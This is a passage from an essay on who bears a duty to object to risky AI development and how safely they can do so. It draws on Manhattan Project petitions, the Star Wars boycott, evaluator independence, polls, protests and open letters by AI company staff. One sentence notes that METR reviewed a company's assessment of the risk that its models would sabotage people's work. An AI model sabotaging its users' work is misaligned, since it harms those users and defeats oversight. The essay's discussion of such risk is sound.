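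In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried persuasion instead. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that an attack on Japan without warning would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to stop it. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists said they had a duty to speak because they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

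James Franck, who chaired the group and had won a Nobel Prize, took the report to Washington himself. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was out of town. Franck left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that it ignored the lives the bomb might save. Stimson may never have seen the report, and the committee advising him had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, later recalled feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

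The third protest had many more signers. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Of his 69 co-signers, 20 were junior scientists or research assistants, and only one had served with him on Franck's committee.

The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explains why the petition never reached Truman. Groves insisted that it go through official channels, which ran through Compton and an army officer to Groves himself. He held it until August, and then an assistant to Stimson filed it as secret. Military authorities had already stopped people from circulating it at Oak Ridge, saying it implied the project had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.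 Many of the project's workers could not have signed because they didn't know what they were building.

Groves found no grounds to punish Szilard. Few of the other signers worked on weapons after the war. Some no longer wanted to, but many could not get security clearance. The National Archives hold two lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. The historian Gene Dannen, who published these details with the text of Szilard's petition, thinks officials probably used the lists for retaliation. If so, signing did little harm to Szilard, a world-famous physicist, but may have ended a junior chemist's career.

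This supports asking well-protected people to sign first. It also shows that protection helps little if the message has to pass through the people it criticises. Szilard had much more success in 1939, when a letter he drafted for Albert Einstein to sign reached President Roosevelt. Einstein's name must have helped, but that letter also urged the government to acquire a weapon, while the petition asked it to hold one back.

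A professor who criticises an AI company has one clear advantage over Manhattan Project scientists such as James Franck, because she can publish without asking permission. The public could not read Franck's arguments until May 1946, nine months after Hiroshima, and even then only in a censored version.

### David Parnas and the Star Wars boycott

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Its managers wanted help from universities, where many researchers could afford to refuse.

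David Parnas, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in Canada, agreed to serve for $1,000 a day on a panel on the computers that would run the SDI missile defence. He resigned on 28 June 1985, after one meeting and two weeks of writing papers on the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* called him the first scientist hired by the SDI office known to have quit.

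*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight essays Parnas had sent with his letter. He argued that large programs become reliable only after people have used them in realistic conditions and corrected the errors they found. Missile defence software would get its first realistic test in a nuclear war, against decoys its designers had never seen and with no time for repairs, so nobody could know beforehand whether it would work.

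Parnas was hard to dismiss as a pacifist or an amateur, because he didn't object to weapons in general and had security clearance and more than eight years' experience with software for military aircraft. He also gave up very little. According to *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), he remained a consultant to the Navy, and he still had his professorship. He remarked that many researchers saw the programme as a "pot of gold", and someone whose laboratory depended on that money would have found the same letter much harder to write.

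Parnas later debated the question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel. Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, judges that Parnas's technical argument was essentially correct and that Seitz did not refute it. Parnas said that nobody could test the system, and Seitz in effect replied that it could be built. Parnas's argument did not stop the programme. An SDI official agreed that existing programming methods would probably be unreliable, but said the research was meant to find better ones.

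Meanwhile, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois had organised a boycott of Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) funding. In the version of the pledge that the American Physical Society reproduces, signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They feared that taking the money would lend their universities' prestige to the programme and help it win support in Congress.

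By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that the signers included 75% of Princeton's physics faculty. By October, the organisers counted nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments among the signers, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*.

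John Kogut, one of the organisers, hoped to slow the programme's growth until Congress had time to reconsider it. Physics Today's *SDI* gives the amounts that the administration requested and Congress approved.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.00 billion | $1.62 billion | 81% |
| 1986 | $4.01 billion | $3.11 billion | 78% |
| 1987 | $5.41 billion | $3.53 billion | 65% |

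Congress cut each budget request more deeply than the last, but the programme's funding still more than doubled in two years. The pledge may have contributed to the cuts, since 49 senators complained in May 1986 that SDI's budget was growing faster than its technology, but tight budgets and technical setbacks would also explain them. The boycott didn't leave the programme short of researchers. Physics Today reported in November 1985 that the SDI office had received about 3,000 inquiries when it began recruiting academics that year, and that up to a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineers had shown some interest in contracts.

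### Who can afford to refuse money

Only people who can do without funding can refuse it as a form of dissent. Some of the most famous signers, such as Steven Weinberg and Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, were theorists who did not need a laser laboratory, so they gave up money they would probably never have requested. A graduate student who signed might have been losing the chance of a first job.

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them the pledge would have meant promising to resign. They wrote a separate letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, and more than 2,000 current and former staff signed it. This was a sensible division of work because the laboratory staff could object without taking a risk that the professors didn't face.

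Even the professors were not entirely safe. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told a Senate committee that he was not particularly interested in funding places where someone was "outspoken in his rejection of department aims". He included basic research unrelated to missiles. The Pentagon then controlled 73% of federal research and development money, according to the physicist Robert Park.

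Pledges can also put pressure on people who can't afford to sign. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the worries about SDI but urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues. A survey supports his caution. It found that physicists opposed deploying the system by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. So a young engineer who took a contract to study lasers was not obviously betraying his profession. Those who can easily refuse should do so and explain why, without treating those who accept as cowards.

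### What AI companies can take away

An AI professor who made a similar pledge would have more to give up than most of those physicists. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI doctorates in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In 2021 the US government, excluding the Defense Department, allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI. Stanford's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.

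Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. This doesn't show that the money changed what anyone said, but evidence from medicine is a reason to worry. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies.

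A company can have influence over a professor even if it doesn't pay her salary. It may give her laboratory free computing credits that her students need to run their experiments, or share data on how people use its products, which nobody else has. It can also suspend her account. Shayne Longpre and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that companies' terms of service can forbid tests that safety researchers need to run, so researchers risk suspension for running them. The group asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith.

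AI companies may have the most influence over a professor with secure funding through her students' job prospects. If most of her students hope to work at the same three or four companies, she may worry that publicly accusing one of those companies will hurt their chances of being hired there. Even if nobody threatens her, she may choose to write about a different problem that year.

We can judge how independent a tenured researcher is from an AI company by asking what would happen to her work if the company withdrew all its support. If she would lose a few thousand dollars of credits, she can speak freely. If her laboratory would close, she has a stronger excuse for silence than her salary suggests, because tenure protects little besides her income. She can reduce her dependence, for example by doing some of her research on models that anyone can download, and she should tell readers what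 the company gives her.

Non-profits have the same problem with donors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is one of the largest funders of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. That doesn't mean he has ever discouraged criticism of the company, but an organisation with several unrelated donors doesn't have to wonder whether criticising Anthropic would endanger its funding.

### Evaluators who need permission

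The non-profit evaluator METR has addressed the problem of financial dependence by not charging companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Dependence on access is a harder problem, because a company can end the access or attach conditions to it. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. Later that year, Anthropic invited METR to review the company's own assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but criticised parts of the argument.

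In September 2026 Sam Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. This would be far better than a few weeks with a finished model. But within weeks the company had dismissed Korbak, METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In their defense of outside auditors, Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

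Their fear doesn't show that OpenAI has cut anything, but the case does show that access depends on people as well as agreements. An evaluator needs insiders who will explain which logs matter and mention things nobody thought to ask about. If those insiders start to worry about losing their jobs, the evaluator can learn less even if it keeps all its formal rights.

Evaluators have some leverage because a company that invites them in wants to be able to say that independent experts have reviewed its work. Before they start, they can use this leverage to get a written agreement that the company may remove secrets from their report but may not change the conclusions. They can also publish a list of what they asked to see and what the company refused to show them. If the company breaks the agreement, they should leave and say so publicly. They should never accept an order to keep quiet like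 the one Rotblat left under.

An evaluator that objected would lose its access, and the work might go to a more compliant competitor. Evaluators will therefore be tempted to accept one more restriction each time, much as employees save their influence for a more important issue. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would remove most of that temptation.

### Speaking for people who can't

Outside researchers with secure funding or private means risk less by objecting than insiders at AI companies do, but they also know less about the companies' work. One proposal is for these researchers to speak publicly on behalf of insiders who can't safely do so themselves. For example, a safety engineer would tell a professor about missing tests, and the professor would tell the public.

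A company can dismiss an outside researcher's warning by saying that she wasn't there. Supporters of SDI used this reply in 1986, saying that so much of the research was classified that most scientists could not draw informed conclusions about it. There was some truth in that, but the secrecy should have cast equal doubt on the claims of the programme's defenders. Physics Today noted that officials spoke of "major breakthroughs" while announcing only a few demonstrations, always timed to coincide with an appearance before a key congressional committee. If outsiders can't check a claim that something is unsafe, they usually can't check a claim that it is safe either.

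Second-hand claims have faults. The engineer may not know that another team ran the same tests, and the professor can't check for herself. Details change when a claim is repeated. A source may also have a grudge that the professor doesn't know about.

Speaking through a professor doesn't make the engineer safe either. If only six people knew that the tests had stopped, the company will soon question all six. By Korbak's account, OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, so an engineer who reads about that case may decide that talking to a professor is as dangerous as talking to a newspaper. The professor should therefore publish what the engineer has told her only if he agrees, and only after they have worked out together who else could have known it.

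The professor can avoid much of this by relying on what anyone can check, as Parnas did. His main argument needed no secret information, because everybody knows that one can't rehearse a nuclear war. If the AI company has published a framework promising three weeks of tests, she can ask publicly whether it completed them, without claiming anything she can't prove. A company that did can easily say so, and if it refuses to answer, journalists and legislators have a reason to keep asking.

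When she needs inside information, she should try to get it from more than one person. Two engineers from different teams who describe the same gap are much better evidence than one, and a former employee can tell her whether the story fits how the company usually works. One argument for Bengio's call to leave is that it would supply more outsiders with recent knowledge, though that knowledge would go out of date. In her article she should separate what she has seen from what people have told her.

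A second-hand claim also only has to persuade someone with the power to demand documents to do so, even if it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. If the engineer is willing, the professor can help him find a lawyer who will pass his list of missing tests to a regulator. The regulator can then ask the company for its records, including test logs, which the company can't dismiss as hearsay the way it could a professor's article.

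## Citizens of the countries that host the companies

A regulator can demand test logs only if a legislature has given it that power, and in the United States and Britain voters choose the legislators. In the worked example, the voter had a one-in-a-million chance of changing the company's decision, which put him last in both rankings that took leverage into account. But there are millions of voters, and most of them risk almost nothing by writing to a representative.

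### Sharing responsibility for what a state permits

In *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (2021), the political philosopher Avia Pasternak argues that citizens should pay, through their taxes, when their state compensates people it has wronged. On this account, people act together when each intends to do their part towards a shared goal, and those who act together share the responsibility to fix what they get wrong. Citizens of a democracy do their part by paying taxes, obeying the law and voting. They therefore share responsibility for their state's policies, even if they disliked the policy or their own part made no difference.

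Schwenkenbecher, in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2024), gives the example of Spain's decision to join the Iraq war in 2003. Polls found that more than 90% of Spaniards opposed it, and many protested. On Pasternak's account, these opponents could still owe a share of any compensation, though nobody could blame them for the war.

A government that lets companies release half-tested models has also adopted a policy. On Pasternak's view, American voters who dislike that policy would still have to help compensate foreign patients harmed by the result. But the argument can't show that anyone has to object beforehand, because citizens who protested would owe the same share afterwards as citizens who never thought about AI.

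Stephanie Collins, in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, a review of Pasternak's book, questions Pasternak's comparison of joining a group to placing a bet, in which people give up control and accept the outcome. She argues that people usually act together to gain control over things they could never influence alone. If she is right, citizens have less reason to accept an equal share of the burden and more reason to use the control they have.

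Candice Delmas argues directly for a duty to object. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018) she takes four common reasons for obeying the law and argues that each can also require people to resist injustice:

- People who must support just institutions must also try to repair them, for example when officials keep the public ignorant of something important.
- Fairness requires people who benefit from a harmful arrangement to stop benefiting or, if leaving would cost them too much, to work for reform.
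- The Samaritan duty requires people to help others who are in evident danger of severe harm, unless helping is too risky.
- Members of a political community owe one another respect for their dignity.

Delmas uses "resistance" to cover petitions, strikes, boycotts and work through legal channels as well as breaking the law, so many of the actions she asks for are undramatic. However, she is writing about oppression, and a government that regulates AI too loosely may only be making a mistake rather than oppressing anyone. The Samaritan duty fits AI best, though people who think the danger is remote will deny that the danger is "evident".

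Fairness matters too, because some citizens gain a great deal from the industry. According to Axios, investors' hopes for AI support roughly 40% of the American stock market, and those shares make up a record third of the country's wealth. Someone whose pension fund grows when AI companies hurry gains from a risk that falls partly on strangers, and so has a greater duty to object than a tenant with no savings, who gains much less.

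### People abroad who have no vote

Many of those strangers live in other countries. Only about one person in twenty lives in the United States or Britain, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm anyone. The all-affected principle holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that, applied strictly, the principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Few people would accept that, but the principle still gives people good reason to complain when another country exposes them to serious danger without consulting them.

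Some people abroad already appeal directly to the host governments. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* announced a march for 14 November 2026 from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one. The organisers wanted Presidents Trump and Xi, who were about to meet, to agree to end the AI arms race. An American who shares their view can at least vote against Trump's party, which French marchers can't do.

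This gives American voters some duty to speak for people abroad, but they should do so modestly. Nobody abroad appointed them, and a patient in Lagos may want better medical models sooner. Voters should press mainly for things that almost anyone at risk could accept, such as completed tests and prompt warnings to other governments after an accident. People abroad also have some leverage. For instance, the European Union can set rules for any model sold in its market.

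### What Americans tell pollsters

A majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to a September poll of 2,140 adults with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026). The result was almost the same as in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a separate question, Pew Research Center (2026) asked about feelings rather than speed, and Napolitan News Service (2026) had voters weigh regulation against competition with China.

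| Poll | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? ("Not sure" allowed) | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| Napolitan News Service, March | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead? | 43% limited, 33% strict, 23% not sure |
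| Pew Research Center, June | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited, more concerned, or both equally? | 9% more excited, 52% more concerned, 37% both |
| Labow, September | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about a quarter about right |

Mentioning China seems to make people less sure, but more of them still chose regulation than the alternative. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), which also forced a choice, found that a majority favored stricter rules even if China might take the lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

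Coxon's resignation in September drew a great deal of attention, but the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed from February. The share who felt more concerned than excited had also stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. The public was probably already worried, and in September more people talked about it or joined a campaign.

Worried people may still do nothing if they don't know whom to trust. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

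### What protests and votes have changed

On 11 July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos*. They asked every chief executive of a major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, writes that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but admired this demand. The demand is clever because a company that accepts it gives up nothing unless its rivals stop too. The difficulty is making the pause credible, since the companies would have to be able to check on one another.

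The organisers, Stop The AI Race, point out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, four months after they demanded one from his company. He may have held this view regardless of their demand, and he did not promise a pause.

Most protests against AI are still small. A walkout on 20 October reached 50 American cities and campuses, but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office (KQED, 2026, *Freeze AI Now*). In Britain, Pause AI's first protest in 2023 had two participants (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). By 21 November 2026 the group could bring out around 1,000 people, and hundreds joined a separate London march on 5 December (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

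The American midterm elections in November involved far more people. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator whom she called "Data Center Darline" in her advertisements. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 had records favourable to the AI industry, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

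That last figure means little unless we know how many Republicans with similar records kept their seats. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of these candidates might have lost whatever they thought about AI. Voters were angry mainly about data centers and the cost of living, so a legislator could satisfy them by moving a data center to another county without requiring any safety tests.

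Public pressure has contributed to some decisions. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center after residents packed its meetings, though the developer kept pursuing the project outside the city. A month earlier, the US Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, after objections from state officials of both parties, child-safety groups and many others. California then passed a frontier safety law, SB 53, and New York and Illinois passed their own. The Senate vote is the better example for AI safety, although governors and attorneys general surely influenced it more than any ordinary citizen who wrote a letter.

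Consumers have less leverage. One cancelled subscription hardly affects a company funded mainly by investors, and the customer can't tell whether a rival tests its models any better. A hospital or university can do more by refusing to buy a model until the seller shows which tests it finished. Bad publicity can also hurt a company. After OpenAI agreed to work with the US military in early 2026, Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described a "full-blown PR crisis", though the protest at OpenAI's headquarters that week drew only about three dozen people.

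None of this justifies violence. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that callers told police a cofounder of the group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and that someone attacked Sam Altman's home about five months later, in April 2026. Delmas defends some forceful resistance to severe oppression, but American voters have lawful means that sometimes work. Attacks also endanger the employees whose objections matter most and give companies a good reason to treat critics as a security problem.

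### The United States, Britain and China

American citizens have more leverage than any other public. Most of the leading companies are subject to American law, and Congress could require tests, audits or a pause. Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of helping China (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), so voters who want one have to persuade Congress or elect a different president. Either will take years, but most citizens can safely try.

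British citizens can usually object as safely as Americans, but with less effect. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American and could move work abroad. Parliament could regulate what DeepMind does in Britain, and the government could press other countries for a treaty. Pull The Plug, which organised the December march, also planned a public discussion of the results of a British citizens' assembly on AI. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people study an issue and make recommendations. These do not bind ministers, but they are more useful to MPs than protest placards.

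In China people can't vote the national government out, and the police can detain protesters for the vague offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Suppose an American's letter has the voter's figures from the worked example, which give a benefit-to-cost ratio of 0.1. If a Chinese citizen who posts the same criticism online has a tenth of the chance of success and an expected cost of 5 units instead of 0.01, the ratio is 0.00002, or 5,000 times lower. The figures are invented, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

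Pasternak reaches a similar result without calculation. She doubts that citizens of highly authoritarian states share responsibility for what their governments do, because repression and indoctrination leave them little chance to decide whether to take part. Collins goes further and wonders whether outsiders should ever claim that people throughout a non-democratic state willingly take part in it.

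That excuses most Chinese citizens, but not all of them equally. In November 2022 crowds in several cities protested against Covid restrictions, and the government lifted most of them within weeks, though economic trouble had already made the policy hard to keep. Public pressure can apparently matter there, but police detained some of the protesters, and nobody can demand that an ordinary person take that risk. A famous computer scientist who advises officials in private is in a much better position to object, and some prominent Chinese scientists have signed international statements on AI dangers. Under the rule, they have a greater duty to object than a student in Chengdu, and probably a greater one than a retired teacher in Ohio.

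### Citizens and visa holders in the same company

Citizenship also matters inside a company. The safety engineer on a visa faced an expected harm of 40 units if he gave a newspaper interview. Suppose 25 of those units come from the danger of having to leave the country. A colleague who knows the same facts but is a citizen would then face an expected harm of 15, which raises the ratio from 0.25 to about 0.67. The colleague still isn't obliged to give an interview, but he should do it before the engineer if one of them has to. The difference matters more for safer kinds of dissent. If the expected harm from handing the director a list of missing tests is 2 units for the engineer and 1 for the citizen, their ratios are 2.5 and 5, so the citizen should hand it over.

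The citizen therefore has a duty to speak before a noncitizen colleague when he knows as much and has about as much influence. Young's parameter of privilege supports the same conclusion. But citizenship is only a rough guide to risk, since a citizen with a sick child may depend on the company's health insurance. Colleagues who trust each other should compare what each would lose.

Like the professor, the citizen needs a colleague's consent before passing on anything that could identify that colleague. Visa holders can help by checking the facts, and should still raise minor problems themselves so that managers don't dismiss two or three citizens as complainers.

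Classified work can put citizens at greater personal risk than their foreign colleagues. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so the staff who see how the Pentagon uses a model will mostly be citizens. They know more about that use, but they could go to prison for telling the public. Their duty is to object through channels authorized to receive classified information, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee.

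### If one vote changes almost nothing

A citizen may reply that no election has ever turned on his vote. Suppose he lives in a close congressional district, where he has a 1 in 50,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, and his representative has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether an AI safety law passes. His chance of deciding the law's fate is then 1 in 50 million. If the law would cut the risk of an accident that kills 10 million people by one percentage point, it would save 100,000 lives on average. His vote is worth

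100,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.002 lives,

the same as a 1 in 500 chance of saving somebody. Most people would spend an hour on that.

The calculation assumes he knows which candidate is better. If he is only 60% sure, and the wrong choice would do as much harm as the right one would do good, the value falls to a fifth, or 0.0004 lives. This is a good argument for Delmas's view that citizens have a further duty to gather information. In a safe seat the chance of deciding the election is practically zero, so his time is better spent on a primary, a letter or a local group.

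Because one citizen has little leverage, there is a limit to how much he or she must do. An hour of reading and a vote are easy to justify, but giving up a career to campaign is not, unless the person has unusual talent or money. Having little leverage doesn't excuse doing nothing, though, because people can easily gain more by joining an organisation, and legislators notice a group that will still be there at the next election.

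### What outsiders don't know

Citizens also lack inside knowledge. Pasternak accepts that a state's deception can cancel its citizens' responsibility, but, as Schwenkenbecher explains, only for "deep" secrets, meaning activities that people would not recognise as part of what they had signed up to. Ordinary official secrecy does not excuse them. Voters can't object to cancelled tests they have never heard of, but anyone who follows the news has had some warning since OpenAI's disclosure in July.

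Citizens' lack of technical knowledge is a better reason for them to be careful about what they demand than to stay silent. They can see that somebody independent should check a model without being able to judge its safety themselves, and they can support the people who do know. Foot reports that tens of thousands joined Pause AI's British campaign within days of Coxon's warning, so they benefited from a risk that he took. Voters who rely on insiders should press their representatives to pass whistleblower protection, because it makes further warnings more likely and they need no technical knowledge to ask for it.

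### Companies that ask the public to act

When AI companies' leaders say that only governments can slow the race, they may be passing their own duty on to voters. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked Washington to act on the grounds that competition keeps any one company from stopping alone. They have a point, but the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws answered in September that AI development would probably outpace government. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they wrote that the companies have "the technical expertise and the moral responsibility" to act, and asked them to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify.

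This objection is a sound complaint against the companies. An executive who calls for regulation can still finish the tests he promised and stop funding campaigns against legislators who would regulate him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that has opposed strict state rules, while his company was asking Washington for help with pacing. But the companies' failure doesn't release voters from their own responsibility, just as the director's silence didn't release the professor. A voter who hears a chief executive ask for regulation can write to him and to her senator to ask which bill each would support.

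## How open letters spread risk and build leverage

An employee who asks his own chief executive the same question risks much more than a voter does. He can reduce that risk by asking together with his colleagues, since it is much harder for a company to dismiss a thousand engineers than one.

Suppose being dismissed would cause the safety engineer 100 units of harm, and the company is willing to dismiss two of the people who sign a letter about the cancelled tests. If it picks them at random from four signers, his expected harm is 100 × 2/4 = 50 units. With 100 signers, it is 2 units. In practice, managers are more likely to pick whoever organised the letter or signed it first, so it helps to list the names alphabetically, as Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues did in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

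A long list protects everyone on it, but somebody has to sign while it is still short.

### Granovetter's threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on the first few people to act. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will, which is the point at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for them. He wrote mostly about riots but also applied the model to strikes, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. For the same reason, an engineer on a visa will probably want to see more names on an open letter before signing than a colleague who is a citizen would.

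Suppose ten employees are deciding whether to sign an open letter. The first will sign alone, the second will sign once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who will sign once nine others have. The first person's signature leads the second to sign, their two signatures lead the third to sign, and this continues until all ten have signed.

Now suppose the second employee has just taken out a mortgage and wants to see two names instead of one. The first employee signs and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two names. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of signatures falls from ten to one.

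Granovetter imagined two crowds of 100 people in a square that differed by a single person. A newspaper would describe one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a "demented troublemaker". He concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what their group does. A chief executive who receives a letter with one signature could easily make this mistake and conclude that only one engineer is unhappy, when nine others were ready to sign.

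The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of staff whose threshold is x or less. If a share r has signed so far, the share who will have signed at the next step is F(r), so starting from zero, signing stops at the first point where

F(r) = r.

Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a normal distribution, in which most people are close to the average. If 100 employees have an average threshold of 25 names and a standard deviation of 12, about four sign, but if the standard deviation is 13, all 100 do, because slightly more people are willing to sign early. Neither a manager nor the letter's organiser could detect such a small difference in advance.

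The model leaves out several influences on when people sign. Some people wait because they are unsure the tests matter, and treat their colleagues' signatures as evidence. Others may decide that a letter with 500 names doesn't need theirs. Someone who expects a crowd to follow may sign earlier than their threshold suggests. Still, the model explains how a company can have many worried employees and no letter.

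### Getting past the first few names

A senior person who signs early can supply the missing second signature. If the research director adds her name to the first employee's, the two people who were waiting for two names sign. That makes four, and the rest follow. If she waited for five others to sign first, she would never sign, because the list would stop at one.

A research director's signature may also make others more willing to sign, since managers will find it awkward to punish an engineer for agreeing with her. This is another reason for people with little to lose to go first. But if the chief executive signs, some staff may sign to please him, so outsiders learn less from their signatures.

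Organisers can also let people sign anonymously, after checking that they work where they say they do. Without that check, one person could invent a hundred signatures. If anonymity brings the second employee's threshold back down to one, all ten sign, provided the others count an anonymous signature as much as a named one. They may not, because people who sign by name want company so that the employer is less likely to single them out, and colleagues the employer can't identify may not give them that protection. If the other eight count only names, they see one, and the letter stops at two signatures. The organisers also have to keep a list of the anonymous signers' names, which a hacker or a court order might expose.

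Another method is to publish the letter only after a set number of people have signed. If that number is three, everyone who signs knows they will appear beside at least two others. That is enough for the first employee and the two who want two other names beside their own. The letter is published with those three names, and the other seven employees then join. With a minimum of two, only the first employee would sign, and a minimum of ten would fail if one person refused. The method takes time, which matters if the release is three days away, and everyone has to trust the person collecting the names.

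### Six appeals by AI company staff

Between June 2024 and July 2026, staff made six joint appeals that differed greatly in how directly they opposed the signers' own employers.

The open letter *A Right to Warn* asked AI companies to end agreements that forbid criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them not to punish anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working for one of the companies.

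Three months later, current and former employees of several companies backed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill with whistleblower protections. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it would slow innovation, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). But Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported that only 37 of the 113 signers worked for companies that opposed the bill, so most were not defying an employer.

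Paoli (2025) reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* that the signers ranged from Whole Foods cashiers to IT support technicians, and that none gave their names publicly. Amazon had announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts the month before, which gave its office staff a new reason to avoid attention. The signers made up less than 0.1% of Amazon's 1.53 million employees.

In the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*, Google and OpenAI staff urged their leaders to stand with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, which had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk unless it dropped certain limits on military use. They argued that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Companies can have thresholds too,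 since each may hold out only while its rivals do. After the government carried out its threat, a smaller group from the same two companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

| Appeal | Date | Request | Signers | Anonymous | Senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn* | June 2024 | Let staff speak about risks without retaliation | 13 | 6 (46%) | No current executives |
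| SB 1047 letter | September 2024 | Make the California bill law | About 120 | Not reported | An Anthropic co-founder and xAI's head of legal |
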